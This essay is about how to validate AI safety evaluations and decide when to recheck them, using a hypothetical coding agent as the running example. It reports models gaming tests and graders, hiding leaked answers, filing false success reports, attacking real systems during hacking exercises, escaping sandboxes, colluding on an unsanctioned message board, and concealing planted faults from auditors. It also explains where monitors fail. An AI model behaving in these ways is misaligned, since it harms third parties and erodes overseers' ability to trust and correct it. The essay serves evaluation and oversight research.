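A model can cheat in NIST's sense without behaving badly. Zvi, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, quotes Anthropic's account of a customer service test in which the model was supposed to refuse a request for a change. It found an unexpected way to help the customer within the rules, which counted as a failure. Anthropic considered the solution creative, and found that the model stopped doing this when the rules explained the policy's purpose more clearly. The low score was a misleading measure of the model's problem-solving, though it might have fairly reflected how well the model respected the policy's intent.

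Disclosure is also a separate issue. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 coding tasks whose answers had leaked into the files it could use. 70.1% of the time, it used a leaked answer without telling the user. Always telling the user would have been more honest, but the score still wouldn't have measured its ability to find the answer itself.

Cheating doesn't always change a score much. When Anthropic improved its method for detecting unintended solutions on BrowseComp, a test of finding information online, Opus 4.6's best single-agent score fell only from 83.97% to 83.73%. In a version with several agents working together, the new method flagged 11 answers. When Anthropic removed the leaks and reran those problems, the agents still got eight right. Testers can sometimes measure the effect of cheating by closing the loophole and repeating the task, which is better than assuming the model couldn't have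 found any of the affected answers without cheating.

Loopholes become harder to find as models improve. During the training of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that some computer-use tasks rewarded guessing passwords. It later judged that about half of its computer-use environments encouraged cheating or made it possible. Its checks had missed these problems partly because it had tested the environments on older models that couldn't find the loopholes. The company's tasks from 2024 may have the same weakness, so it should have a current model search them for shortcuts before using them again.

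### When suppressing awareness changes little

Testers can't make a capable model forget that tests exist, but they can suppress some of the relevant internal activity and see whether it behaves worse. Anthropic tried this on 200 audit scenarios for Mythos 5, chosen because the model often mentioned testing in them:

| Direction suppressed | Spoken evaluation awareness | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
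| Acting differently when observed | Clearly lower | Higher |
| Being under monitoring | No significant change | Higher |
| Being in a simulated test | No clear change | No clear change |
| Five unrelated control directions | No consistent change | Some changes comparable to the largest above |

The increases in misbehavior were modest. The largest were in accepting claims of authorization that the model couldn't verify and bypassing steps that required human approval. The controls make these increases harder to interpret, because suppressing a direction unrelated to testing sometimes had an effect of similar size. The transcripts that changed most are more informative. In them, the model often noticed a problem while reasoning, then went ahead anyway or left the problem out of its answer. Anthropic suggests that evaluation awareness may do more to help the model act on its concerns than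 to help it notice them.

Results were similar for an earlier model, Mythos Preview. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of that model's system card, suppressing awareness made it cooperate more with harmful requests but had little effect on deception or power-seeking. Even with its awareness suppressed, it misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without steering. This is good evidence that Mythos Preview's better audit results weren't just due to evaluation awareness, since any awareness in the two older models could still have improved their scores.

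Suppose the developer of the company's agent suppresses one of these directions during the 40 impossible tasks, and the number of false reports rises from one to two. So this direction, at this strength, probably wasn't preventing many false reports on these tasks, but the agent might still behave differently if it believed nobody was testing it. The instruments agree so weakly that suppressing one direction may leave other forms of awareness intact. Anthropic also used a very low strength, about 1% of the typical size of the model's internal activity, to avoid damaging the model's answers.

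The average can also hide changes in opposite directions. Some models take harmful actions after deciding that a situation isn't real, and suppressing their awareness of being tested could make them more careful. If the same steering made the agent less honest on other tasks, the average might hardly change. The company should compare the results task by task.

Even if suppressing the agent's awareness of being tested changes no individual result, the agent may be following habits it learned from graders and no longer needs to think about. Those habits could disappear in real work if they depend on details found only in training tasks, and suppressing awareness wouldn't reveal this. A small effect also doesn't show that steering would expose a model that was deliberately hiding its misconduct. To find out, testers would need to try steering on a model they already know behaves well only when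 it expects a test.

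## Testing the evaluation against planted faults and real incidents

To test an evaluation, testers can deliberately train a fault into a model and count how often auditors who haven't been told what the fault is find it. Real incidents provide a second check, since a good evaluation should have given some warning of them.

### Hiding a fault for auditors to find

In an early example, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to cheat for reward and conceal this objective, then had four teams investigate it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams succeeded. That is encouraging, but the exercise covered only one fault and four attempts, and it can't be repeated with people who already know the answer. In another exercise, by Taylor and colleagues (2025), access to only the models' inputs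 and outputs was not enough to identify the models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

To get more data, Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with a model and built 56 targets from Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model:

1. They chose 14 faults, such as agreeing with users who are wrong, inventing citations and subtly favoring Russia's interests.
2. They trained in each fault by two methods. Some targets learned from 3,000 conversations that showed the fault, mixed with as many normal ones. Others learned from 40,000 invented documents that described it.
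3. They trained the targets not to confess, again by two methods. The milder one had the target imitate evasive answers, and the harsher one also penalized confessions.

Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each target 16 times with each set of tools. Each investigation ended with ten guesses and counted as a success if any guess described the fault.

| What the investigator could use | Successful investigations |
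|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus transcripts from a Petri audit | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that got the target to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that got the target to continue raw text | 58.0% |

A company that could act on only one diagnosis would do worse than these figures. But Haiku 4.5 is a small model that newer models outperform, so a better investigator might find more.

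Investigators' success rate depended heavily on how the target had learned its fault. Averaged across the tools, they succeeded 51.3% of the time on targets trained with documents and the milder method of teaching them not to confess, but only 22.2% of the time on targets trained with conversations and the harsher method. On the second group, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Testing the best tool only on the easier targets, where it succeeded 86.6% of the time, would have led someone to badly overestimate how well it worked overall.

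One of the 14 faults is close to what the company fears. When a programming problem is impossible, the target writes code that returns the answers the checks expect and presents it as a complete solution. A sparse autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a strong hint. But the investigators kept asking general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the fault.

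In another case, the target became increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Summaries of the Petri transcripts described this directly, but investigators mistook it for sycophancy, a more familiar fault.

### How an automated audit narrows the search

A Petri audit can find only behavior that its scenarios bring out and its judge scores highly. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the original version of Petri with 106 default seeds on every target. They added each transcript's scores for concerning and bizarre behavior and gave the investigator the 50 transcripts with the highest totals.

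The Petri transcripts helped investigators identify some faults and made others harder to identify. Investigators identified the target that gave in to users in 41 of 64 investigations with the transcripts, compared with 17 using chat alone. For the target that withheld information from users who might harm animals, the number fell from 60 with chat alone to 37 with the transcripts. Most of the default seeds gave the target a chance to commit high-stakes sabotage, which has little to do with animals.

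The transcripts also changed what the investigators did next. Those who read the summaries questioned the target about a third as often as those who only had chat. In half of these investigations, they used their questions to follow up ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, which investigators with chat alone almost never raised. A company that starts with a standard audit could narrow its search in the same way, so it would be better to have one group look at the agent before seeing any audit results, and to base some of the seeds on the agent's actual work.

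### Faults that people can imagine

People devised all 14 faults, including odd ones such as growing defensive about the dignity of inanimate objects, and each can be described in a sentence. The success rates therefore measure how well an audit finds faults that people can imagine. Nobody could have planted KataGo's blind spot for rings of stones, for example, before researchers found it.

The researchers also introduced the faults artificially. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and fairly readable part of a model's internal activity, so planted faults may be easier to find than faults that develop gradually over a long RL run. In one respect planted faults may be harder to find, because the researchers trained the target models not to disclose them, while a model with a natural fault may have no tendency to hide it.

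A partial remedy is to plant a cause instead of a fault. Anthropic trained a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 in environments that encouraged cheating, then put it in a simplified simulation of a real attack by AI agents on the company Hugging Face. The variant carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while eight production models never did. The researchers had rewarded cheating on tasks, not attacks on other companies, so the training led to a fault they hadn't directly planted. But they chose the scenario that revealed it, so the experiment still depended on someone having seen this kind of failure before.

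The company could similarly ask the agent's developer to train a copy of the agent with a grader that only counts passed checks. The company would then run its 40 impossible tasks on the copy. If the copy cheated on the checks but wrote no false reports, that would confirm that counting false reports misses this failure.

### Looking for faults without naming them first

Some methods don't require a list of faults. In model diffing, testers look for systematic differences between two models. Minder and colleagues (2025), whose work Sheshadri and colleagues describe, had an agent compare a model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. The agent inferred the subject of the fine-tuning significantly more accurately than methods that only prompted the model. Testers can also compare what the models write, which doesn't require access to their internals.

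Having the target write the user's messages also helps investigators find faults that nobody suspects. One AuditBench target gave only positive feedback to people from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. Investigators who could only chat with the target rarely noticed, since they had no reason to claim to work there. But when the target wrote the user's side, it produced users who said they were from Anthropic. Investigators followed this up and identified the fault in 15 of 16 investigations of one version of the target and 14 of 16 of another.

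Testers can also have software cluster transcripts by similarity, then read the smallest clusters and any that contain far more transcripts from one model than from the other. If the company did this with its two agents' logs from all 200 tasks, it might find that the 2026 agent often opens the file containing the checks before writing any code, which the 2024 agent never did. A programmer would want to know why, even though opening the file isn't a failure in itself.

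A model asked to find differences will nearly always find some, so the company should look for them in half the tasks and confirm them in the other half. A comparison also can't reveal a fault that both agents share. Most published successes with these methods are on planted faults, so they don't show how often the methods would find a fault nobody had imagined.

### What a clean result is worth

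If an audit finds nothing, the chance that the model is faulty depends on how likely a fault was beforehand and how often the audit catches one. Suppose that 10% of agents like the company's have a serious fault, and that the audit raises a false alarm on 5% of sound agents. For 1,000 agents:

| | Audit catches 90% of faults | Audit catches 30% of faults |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty agents that pass | 10 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
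| Sound agents that pass | 855 of 900 | 855 of 900 |
| Chance that an agent that passes is faulty | 10 / 865 = 1.2% | 70 / 925 = 7.6% |

Passing the first audit cuts the chance of a fault from 10% to 1.2%. Passing the second cuts it only to 7.6%, which is hardly better than no audit. An audit with AuditBench's plain-chat success rate of 35.5% would leave it at about 7%. An alarm is more informative than a pass in both cases, since it would raise the chance of a fault to 67% with the first audit and 40% with the second.

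The company doesn't know the true detection rate, and the rate will change if training starts to produce a different mix of faults. It should try the calculation with several values. If it would let the agent change live software at 1.2% but not at 7.6%, its decision depends on the detection rate, and it needs to measure that rate.

Repeated trials can limit how common a failure is likely to be. An agent that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 300 independent trials in a row (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049). So after 300 trials with no failures, the company can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. When there are no failures, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives approximately this upper limit. The company's own result is much weaker, because one false report in 40 tasks is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%.

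Even a 1% failure rate may be too high, since an agent that does 10,000 jobs a month could then fail 100 times. The limit also covers only failures that the judge recognizes, on tasks like those in the test. If the 300 trials are 100 repeats of three stories, the result is weak evidence about a fourth.

### What users report

Anthropic has said that its models' behavior in use has broadly matched its pre-release assessments. Outsiders have had limited means of checking the company's claims about risk. For example, METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the August 2026 report itself.

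Users publicly complain about many companies' agents, including that the agents claim to have done more than they did. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 such reports, which a language model sorted into categories. The largest category is overeagerness, at 43.4%. Another 43.1% are labeled "other misalignment", which suggests that the remaining categories poorly describe much of what users see. None of the categories it counts is just for false claims of success. The closest are metric spoofing, at 2.4%, and test tampering, at 1.2%.

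These reports are unverified, and about 79% describe negligible or minor harm. Users also report only what they notice, so the collection will contain few failures that look normal. But the "other" group would be a good source of new test ideas.

*Documented AI Agent Incidents* is a smaller catalogue of 44 cases in which agents clearly went against the user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent exceeded its task and showed some deception, as a person might after overstepping. In the other 19, at least one of these behaviors was missing. The cases aren't a random sample, so they can't show how often the two behaviors occur together. But a test that looked only for deception would probably have missed some of the overreach.

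### The British incident and its replays

In late July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a routine test of hacking ability. AISI's *Incident Report* says it runs such tests with internet access and some safety filters off to see what the models can do. In the most serious case, according to AISI (2026), Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs.

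These actions fit existing categories, since most lists of failures include deception and unauthorized access. An earlier AISI study of cheating on its hacking tests was also a partial warning. AISI counted a model as cheating if it went outside the task's scope or broke an explicit rule, and treated the cheating rates it measured as minimums because its monitor could miss cases. The Decoder reported that every frontier model in the study had tried to cheat. Some models took an action after noting that it was against the rules.

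But deceiving a stranger is different from breaking the rules of an exercise, and AISI said it hadn't anticipated the extent or severity of what happened. The testers had misconfigured the task so that it had no apparent solution. They also hadn't told the models to avoid manipulating people, because, as Cyber Daily quotes AISI, "it was not clear that such instructions were necessary" for models with alignment training. Few people would think to give a human security tester that instruction, but the assumption that a model wouldn't need it either proved wrong.

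Clean results on other tests could not have ruled this out. Earlier in the year, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had tested four models for sabotage of safety research and found no confirmed cases (*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). A model could pass that test and still attack a stranger's project when stuck on a task.

AISI later recreated the situation in simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that Mythos 5 often decided its targets were part of the exercise and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly, although the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

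These replays make it harder to dismiss a model's bad behavior in a test on the grounds that the model had concluded nothing was real. If a model can reason its way to that conclusion whenever a task is difficult, it may do the same outside a test. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat such behavior as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

### Four incidents that audits did not predict

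Anthropic found similar cases in its own records. In four incidents, Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during hacking exercises. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it on. In one incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, and 15 real systems installed it. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the exercise's fictional target.

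Anthropic says that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It had never tested models on a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and couldn't be solved within the rules. But it doesn't consider the failures a new kind. It attributes them to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. Earlier system cards had described milder examples of both. On this account, the audits had suitable categories of failure but lacked the right scenarios.

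That seems mostly right, but a person who planted malicious software would usually also try to hide the evidence. In these four incidents, Anthropic found no attempt at concealment and no goal beyond finishing the exercise. The individual actions were easy to recognize, but a monitor that searched for signs of a cover-up would have found nothing.

Biased reasoning misled people and monitors too. In July, Anthropic said the models had apparently attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It later concluded that it shouldn't have made such a strong claim based on a model's stated beliefs. When researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but attacked about as often. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A monitor that read the model's reasoning would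 have missed this incident, because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated.

Anthropic then built tests based on these incidents. In one, the only way to finish a hacking exercise is to go outside its scope. In the other, an ordinary coding task requires the model to probe or break out of its sandbox, the closed environment it works in. The results for eight models were:

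| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 did worse than its other production models in every replication, but its chart shows Sonnet 4.6 trying to leave the sandbox more often than Mythos 5. The two tests are meant to measure related kinds of recklessness, yet a model's rate on one poorly predicts its rate on the other. Someone who ran only the sandbox test would have thought that Mythos 5.1 had no problem left.

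The absolute rates may be too high because the automated auditor tries to provoke bad behavior. The newer models also took severely harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Anthropic has made these scenarios standard in its pre-release testing. This will show whether the same failure returns, but the company expects that other gaps remain.

### Agents that cooperated

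In July 2026, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, while working on a benchmark of hacking skills. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the benchmark's automated scorer worked so they could fool it or tamper with it.

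Existing categories cover a single agent that hacks a system or cheats a grader. They fit less well when some agents risk failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest, as happened here. People also cheat in groups, so the behavior is recognizable, but an audit in which one investigator talks to one target is unlikely to find it.

Testing a single agent may miss much of the cheating that occurs when agents work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), published that November, studied 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% copied it, and 34% still cheated even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat they saw. If the company plans to run several copies of its agent with shared notes, it should plant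 a cheat in the notes and see whether the others copy it.

OpenAI agents also took over a German wiki about coding and made more than 15,000 edits, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it. According to Fortune (2026), the company called the incident misalignment similar to cases it had already disclosed, and argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents. If the incident was similar to those cases, existing categories could name the failure. But evaluators can't check their tests against incidents they don't hear about, and a case that looks familiar to a developer might still have shown evaluators a scenario their tests lacked.

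### Tests that gave a warning

After these incidents, AISI used Petri to build a fully simulated test for attacks of the same kind. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 2026) reports that AISI ran the test with GPT-6 Astra's hacking safeguards off, before the model's public release. GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did. An automated audit could therefore detect the failure once someone knew which situation to simulate.

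Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had also shelved a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it fell short of the company's standards in its own alignment tests. The release had been planned for October. The reported problems were deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks, both familiar categories. This is the outcome evaluators want, but it can't show how accurate the tests were because the model never reached the public.

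The most recent figures come from the security company Gray Swan, which began publishing cheating rates for agents in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the percentage of runs in which each model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the highest rate as 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

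The large differences between models are probably real, but the smallest ones may not be. Gray Swan repeats each variant of a scenario five times. If every scenario had only one variant, there would be 125 runs, and a rate of 0.8% would mean the model cheated in one run. The true number of runs is probably higher, but 0.8% and 1.1% are still too close to rank the two models confidently.

Gray Swan defines cheating broadly. In one example, an agent that had to free up space deleted a large file that another team was using, then finished without reporting the deletion. A person might call this careless. The company's count of false reports would not include this omission, but Gray Swan detects it because the test checks what the agent did to its environment.

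Measured cheating rates also depend heavily on how testers look for cheating. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) individually examined 1,518 runs on one set of hacking tasks and found cheating in 37.1% of the successful runs under the standard instructions. Earlier audits of similar tasks had found 0.3% and 3.4%. The models and counting methods differed, so better detection may not explain the whole gap. Strict instructions not to cheat reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5% of runs, but some of the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the test's infrastructure. A tester who checked only for web searches would have overestimated how well the instructions worked.

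Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that cheating on minor tasks is a sign of worse behavior when more is at stake. This is natural to believe about a person, but it needs testing for models. The developer of any model on Gray Swan's list could test it by comparing the model's cheating rate with its conduct in simulated attacks like AISI's.

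## Deciding when and how to revalidate an evaluation

No company can repeat every check each time a model changes. Anthropic alone published system cards for four new models in the twelve weeks to September 1, 2026. The company with the coding agent therefore needs a short list of events that trigger revalidation, with the check to start with after each one.

### When to check again

| Trigger | First check | Result that should change the decision |
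|---|---|---|
| A new training method, or new graders in training | Examine the work behind a sample of good scores | A serious fault that left the score unchanged |
| A new judge model | Have it rescore reports that people have already marked | It disagrees with people more often than the old judge did |
| A new use | Run the test under the new conditions, such as longer jobs or no supervision | The score gets clearly worse, or the test can't reproduce the conditions |
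| An incident the test didn't predict | Recreate the situation in a simulation | An agent with a good score repeats the failure |
| Scores that stop varying | Test an agent with a known fault | It scores as well as the others |

When several triggers occur together, checking the judge first makes sense because most of the other checks rely on its verdicts. The company's 2026 agent sets off at least three triggers. Its developer trained it heavily with RL, the company wants to stop reading the agent's logs, and the agent's one false report in 40 leaves almost no room for a later agent to do better.

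Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, warns that providers can update a model without announcing it, and considers this the greatest threat to reproducing a result. The software around a model can change too. Anthropic reports that Gray Swan labeled some test runs "without thinking" when a new default setting had turned thinking on. The company could guard against this by rerunning a few dozen saved tasks every month and investigating any sudden change.

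### Keep, narrow, repair or retire

If the first check finds nothing wrong, the company can keep using the test as before. It should record what it checked, so the next person doesn't mistake an old result for a recent one.

If the score still supports part of the conclusion, the company can narrow the claim. For example, "the agent is honest about its work" might become "the agent rarely claims a success that its log contradicts". Lin similarly recommends that researchers name a measure after the behavior it records, and use the human word only after showing that the measure is equivalent in people and models. In Lin's example, a test of "LLM selfhood" becomes a test of "self-referential response consistency", which is clumsier but harder to misread.

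Repairing the test means changing it to catch what it missed. Scores from the repaired test can't be compared with old ones until the company has run some earlier agents on the new version or linked the two versions through anchor items.

A company can retire a test when the results no longer support any conclusion that affects a decision, or when repairing the test would cost more than building a new one. The company should still keep the old tasks and transcripts, since it may need them to investigate a later incident.

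It helps to write down beforehand which result would lead to which decision, because a team that wants to launch an agent next week can find a reason to dismiss almost any warning. Until the evidence is available, narrowing the evaluation's conclusion is a sensible default, because people can then keep using the agent without relying on the doubtful part.

### How a changing mix of faults weakens a clean result

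A test can become less informative even if it detects each kind of fault as well as it ever did. Suppose the company's test catches 90% of human-like faults and 30% of non-human ones. If a tenth of all serious faults are non-human, the overall detection rate is:

0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 30% = 84%

If training changes so that half of the faults are non-human, the rate falls:

0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30% = 60%

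Now suppose, as before, that 10% of agents have a serious fault and that the test raises a false alarm on 5% of sound agents. For 1,000 agents:

| | A tenth of faults are non-human | Half of faults are non-human |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty agents that pass | 16 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Sound agents that pass | 855 of 900 | 855 of 900 |
| Chance that an agent that passes is faulty | 16 / 871 = 1.8% | 40 / 895 = 4.5% |

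If the company will stop reading logs only when this chance is below 3%, the same clean result now leads to the opposite decision.

Non-human faults also make up a larger share of the missed faults, rising from 7 of 16 in the first case to 35 of 40 in the second. In the second case, adding more tasks of the existing kind would help little. Even if the test caught every human-like fault, the chance would fall only from 4.5% to 3.9%. Doubling the detection rate for non-human faults to 60% would lower it to 2.8%.

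The company can measure some of these inputs much better than others:

| Input | Value used | How well the company can measure it today |
|---|---|---|
| Detection of human-like faults | 90% | Roughly, by planting faults |
| Detection of non-human faults | 30% | Only for faults that someone has thought of or found |
| False alarms | 5% | Roughly, by having people examine agents that seem sound |
| Share of faults that are non-human | 10% or 50% | A guess, because incident records leave out faults nobody noticed |
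| Agents with a serious fault | 10% | A guess, informed by the record of earlier agents |

The guesses matter more than the false alarm rate, which is easier to measure. Tripling the false alarm rate to 15% raises the chance of a hidden fault only from 4.5% to 5.0%. Doubling the share of faulty agents to 20% raises it from 4.5% to 9.5%.

Even the measurable inputs are uncertain when there are few planted faults. If the test catches 12 of 20, the estimated detection rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 36% to 81%. The chance of a fault after a clean result could then be from 2.2% to 7.0%, so the company can't tell whether it exceeds its 3% limit. If the test caught 60 of 100 planted faults, the range would be 3.4% to 5.6%, which is entirely above the limit.

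Running the test ten times on each of the 20 faulty agents would show precisely how often it catches those 20 faults, but very little about whether it would catch a different one. The interval is also valid only if the planted faults are a fair sample of the faults that training produces, which nobody can currently check.

### The coding agent from start to finish

Here is how the whole procedure might go for the company, again with invented figures:

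1. **Check the judge.** The company plans to use a newer judge model, so it has that model rescore 100 reports that staff marked in 2024. The new judge agrees with staff on 97 of them, as the old one did. The company accepts the new judge.
2. **Look behind the good scores.** A programmer examines the agent's work on the 40 impossible tasks and finds three where it passed every check. One of those tasks turns out to be possible. On the other two, the agent wrote code that recognized the checks and returned the expected answers. Its reports matched the logs, so the test had counted all three as honest.
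3. **Narrow the claim.** The company goes on reading the logs and tells the developer about the cheating. It now treats the score only as evidence that the agent rarely contradicts its own log.
4. **Measure what the test misses.** The developer trains 20 faulty copies of the agent, ten with human-like faults and ten with non-human ones, without telling the company what the faults are. The test catches nine of the first ten and three of the others.
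5. **Repair the test.** The company adds checks that the agent hasn't seen, marks reports down for serious omissions, and counts false reports of failure on the 160 possible tasks. The developer supplies 20 copies with new faults, and the repaired test catches 17.
6. **Decide again.** The developer retrains the agent, and the new version passes the repaired test.

With a detection rate of 17 in 20, or 85%, the chance of a hidden fault is 1.7%, well below the limit. But the interval for the detection rate runs from 62% to 97%, so the chance of a hidden fault could be anywhere from 4.2% down to 0.4%. The 10% starting assumption also looks optimistic, because the previous version cheated and a repair can leave variants of the same fault behind, as happened with KataGo. If the company assumes 20% instead, the chance is 3.8% at the 85% detection rate.

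As a compromise, the company stops reading logs for changes it can easily reverse and keeps reading them for everything else. It also keeps examining the work behind a random sample of clean reports, which may reveal a fault that nobody thought to plant.

If the programmer had found no cheating in the second step, the company would still have needed the planted faults, because forty tasks might have given the agent too few opportunities to cheat.

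### What established testing practice asks for

Psychologists have written rules for putting old tests to new uses. The main American guide is *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which the professional associations for education, psychology and measurement (AERA, APA and NCME) have published jointly since 1966. Under the *Standards*, anyone who uses a test in a way that nobody has validated is responsible for justifying that use, with new evidence if necessary. So the company can't rely on whoever validated the test in 2024 to justify a new use.

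An older edition also says that the people who try out new questions before a test goes into use should be as representative as possible of the people the test is for, according to the California State Personnel Board's *Summary of the Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2003). This is harder with AI because an evaluator can't try out a task on next year's model. Developers can at least repeat the tryout when a new model arrives. Anthropic had not done this for some of the computer-use environments that turned out to reward cheating, even after it had improved how it checked them.

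Existing models can partly substitute for a model that doesn't exist yet. Anthropic found that weaker models could find more of the loopholes that stronger models later exploited when given much more computing time and suitable software and instructions. A company could use the same approach to look for shortcuts in its tasks before it buys a new agent.

Rules written for people don't cover every problem with models. Lin gives the example of a test in which GPT-4 had to work out what a character wrongly believes. Its accuracy fell from 97.5% to 0% when an object was on a box instead of in it. Lin therefore adapts the psychologists' methods into a workflow with six stages:

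1. Define the claim.
2. Validate the test.
3. Design the experiment.
4. Run it and record the exact model, date, settings and prompts.
5. Analyze the results without treating repeated answers from one model as independent.
6. Keep the conclusions within what the evidence supports.

The amount of evidence needed depends on the claim. A researcher who uses a model to sort texts mainly needs to show that it agrees with human coders. Claiming that a model has a trait requires much more, including evidence that the test gives stable results when reworded, that its items measure the same trait, and that its scores relate to other measures as expected. The company's narrowed claim is closer to the first kind, while "the agent is honest" is clearly the second.

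Lin also treats findings about a model used as a research tool as specific to that model unless there is evidence that they generalize. In one comparison Lin cites, no model family consistently did best across 11 text-sorting tasks. Lin calls performance across model versions a critical check for tests that people intend to reuse. Researchers who want to interpret a difference between versions as a difference in the trait itself may first need to establish measurement invariance.

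That last requirement is reasonable, but an evaluator will rarely have enough models to meet it. A researcher can wait or leave a claim out of the paper, but the company has to decide what to do with its agent in the meantime. This is another reason to narrow the claim instead of waiting for complete evidence.

### What developers do now

Anthropic's system cards contain examples of all four decisions, although the company doesn't describe them that way. In June 2026, Anthropic was still reporting results on Agent Red Teaming, a benchmark for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. A single attack succeeded 0.1% of the time against each of the three newest models, and their results differed only when an attacker had many attempts. Anthropic kept the benchmark for consistency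 with earlier cards because it hadn't found a replacement that allowed fair comparisons.

Anthropic retired the benchmark with its next model, Claude Sonnet 5. The replacement again shows clear differences between developers. In July, Anthropic reported that an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Keeping a saturated test for a few weeks while looking for a better one does little harm, as long as nobody treats another near-perfect score as new information.

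A near-perfect score can also hide a serious weakness. Anthropic reported in July that an automated attacker succeeded in only 0.56% of attempts against Opus 5 on 40 coding scenarios. For the September card, Gray Swan built a stronger attacker, trained for longer on more varied attacks. It succeeded in 90.93% of attempts against the same model, according to Anthropic. The test setup had also changed, but that explains little of the increase, since the old attacker succeeded in only 2.68% of attempts under the September setup. Real attackers couldn't practice on the test scenarios as this one did, so the 90.93% rate doesn't estimate the risk in ordinary use. Still, the July score evidently showed little more than that Opus 5 could resist one particular attacker.

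Evaluators should also check which model answered before they compare scores. By the time of the September results, Anthropic had started running outside tests with its safety filters on, and these filters pass some requests to an older model. In the test of Claude Fable 5.1 (the public version of Mythos 5.1) with the old attacker, Opus 4.8 produced 95% of the valid responses, including all those in which the attack succeeded. The reported success rate of 9.26% is therefore useful to a customer who will get the same mixture of models, but it is almost no evidence about Fable 5.1 itself.

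Small updates to a test can also affect its results. In June, Anthropic replaced the model that grades a test of harmful coding requests and warned that results might look slightly different. Further updates followed. Opus 5 refused 89.0% of the harmful requests in the July card and 83.6% in the September card, while the figure for Mythos 5 hardly changed. Anthropic attributes such differences to changes in the evaluation. It also rescored the earlier models. Otherwise, a reader might have mistaken the change in the test for a difference between models.

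The test of influence campaigns shows how quickly an updated test can become too easy. In July, Anthropic made the simulated social media platforms more realistic, enlarged the campaigns, revised the scoring and reran several earlier models. The ranking changed slightly. Opus 4.8 had beaten Mythos 5 in both scenarios in June, but Mythos 5 did better in one of them on the new version. Mythos 5 scored 24.0 and 23.5 out of 32 on that version. By September, Mythos 5.1 scored 29.5 and 28.5, close to the maximum.

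Anthropic declared this result inconclusive. The relevant threshold depends partly on whether a model can win people's trust and change their beliefs over a long period without their noticing. Harder simulated campaigns would leave room for higher scores, but wouldn't show what happens to real people. Anthropic says it is developing a more realistic evaluation and strengthening its safeguards in the meantime. It's fair to call the evidence inconclusive, but that shouldn't count as a pass. Because the score was in the range Anthropic had linked to the threshold, the cautious course is to treat the model as having crossed it, and apply the corresponding safeguards, until a better test shows that it hasn't.

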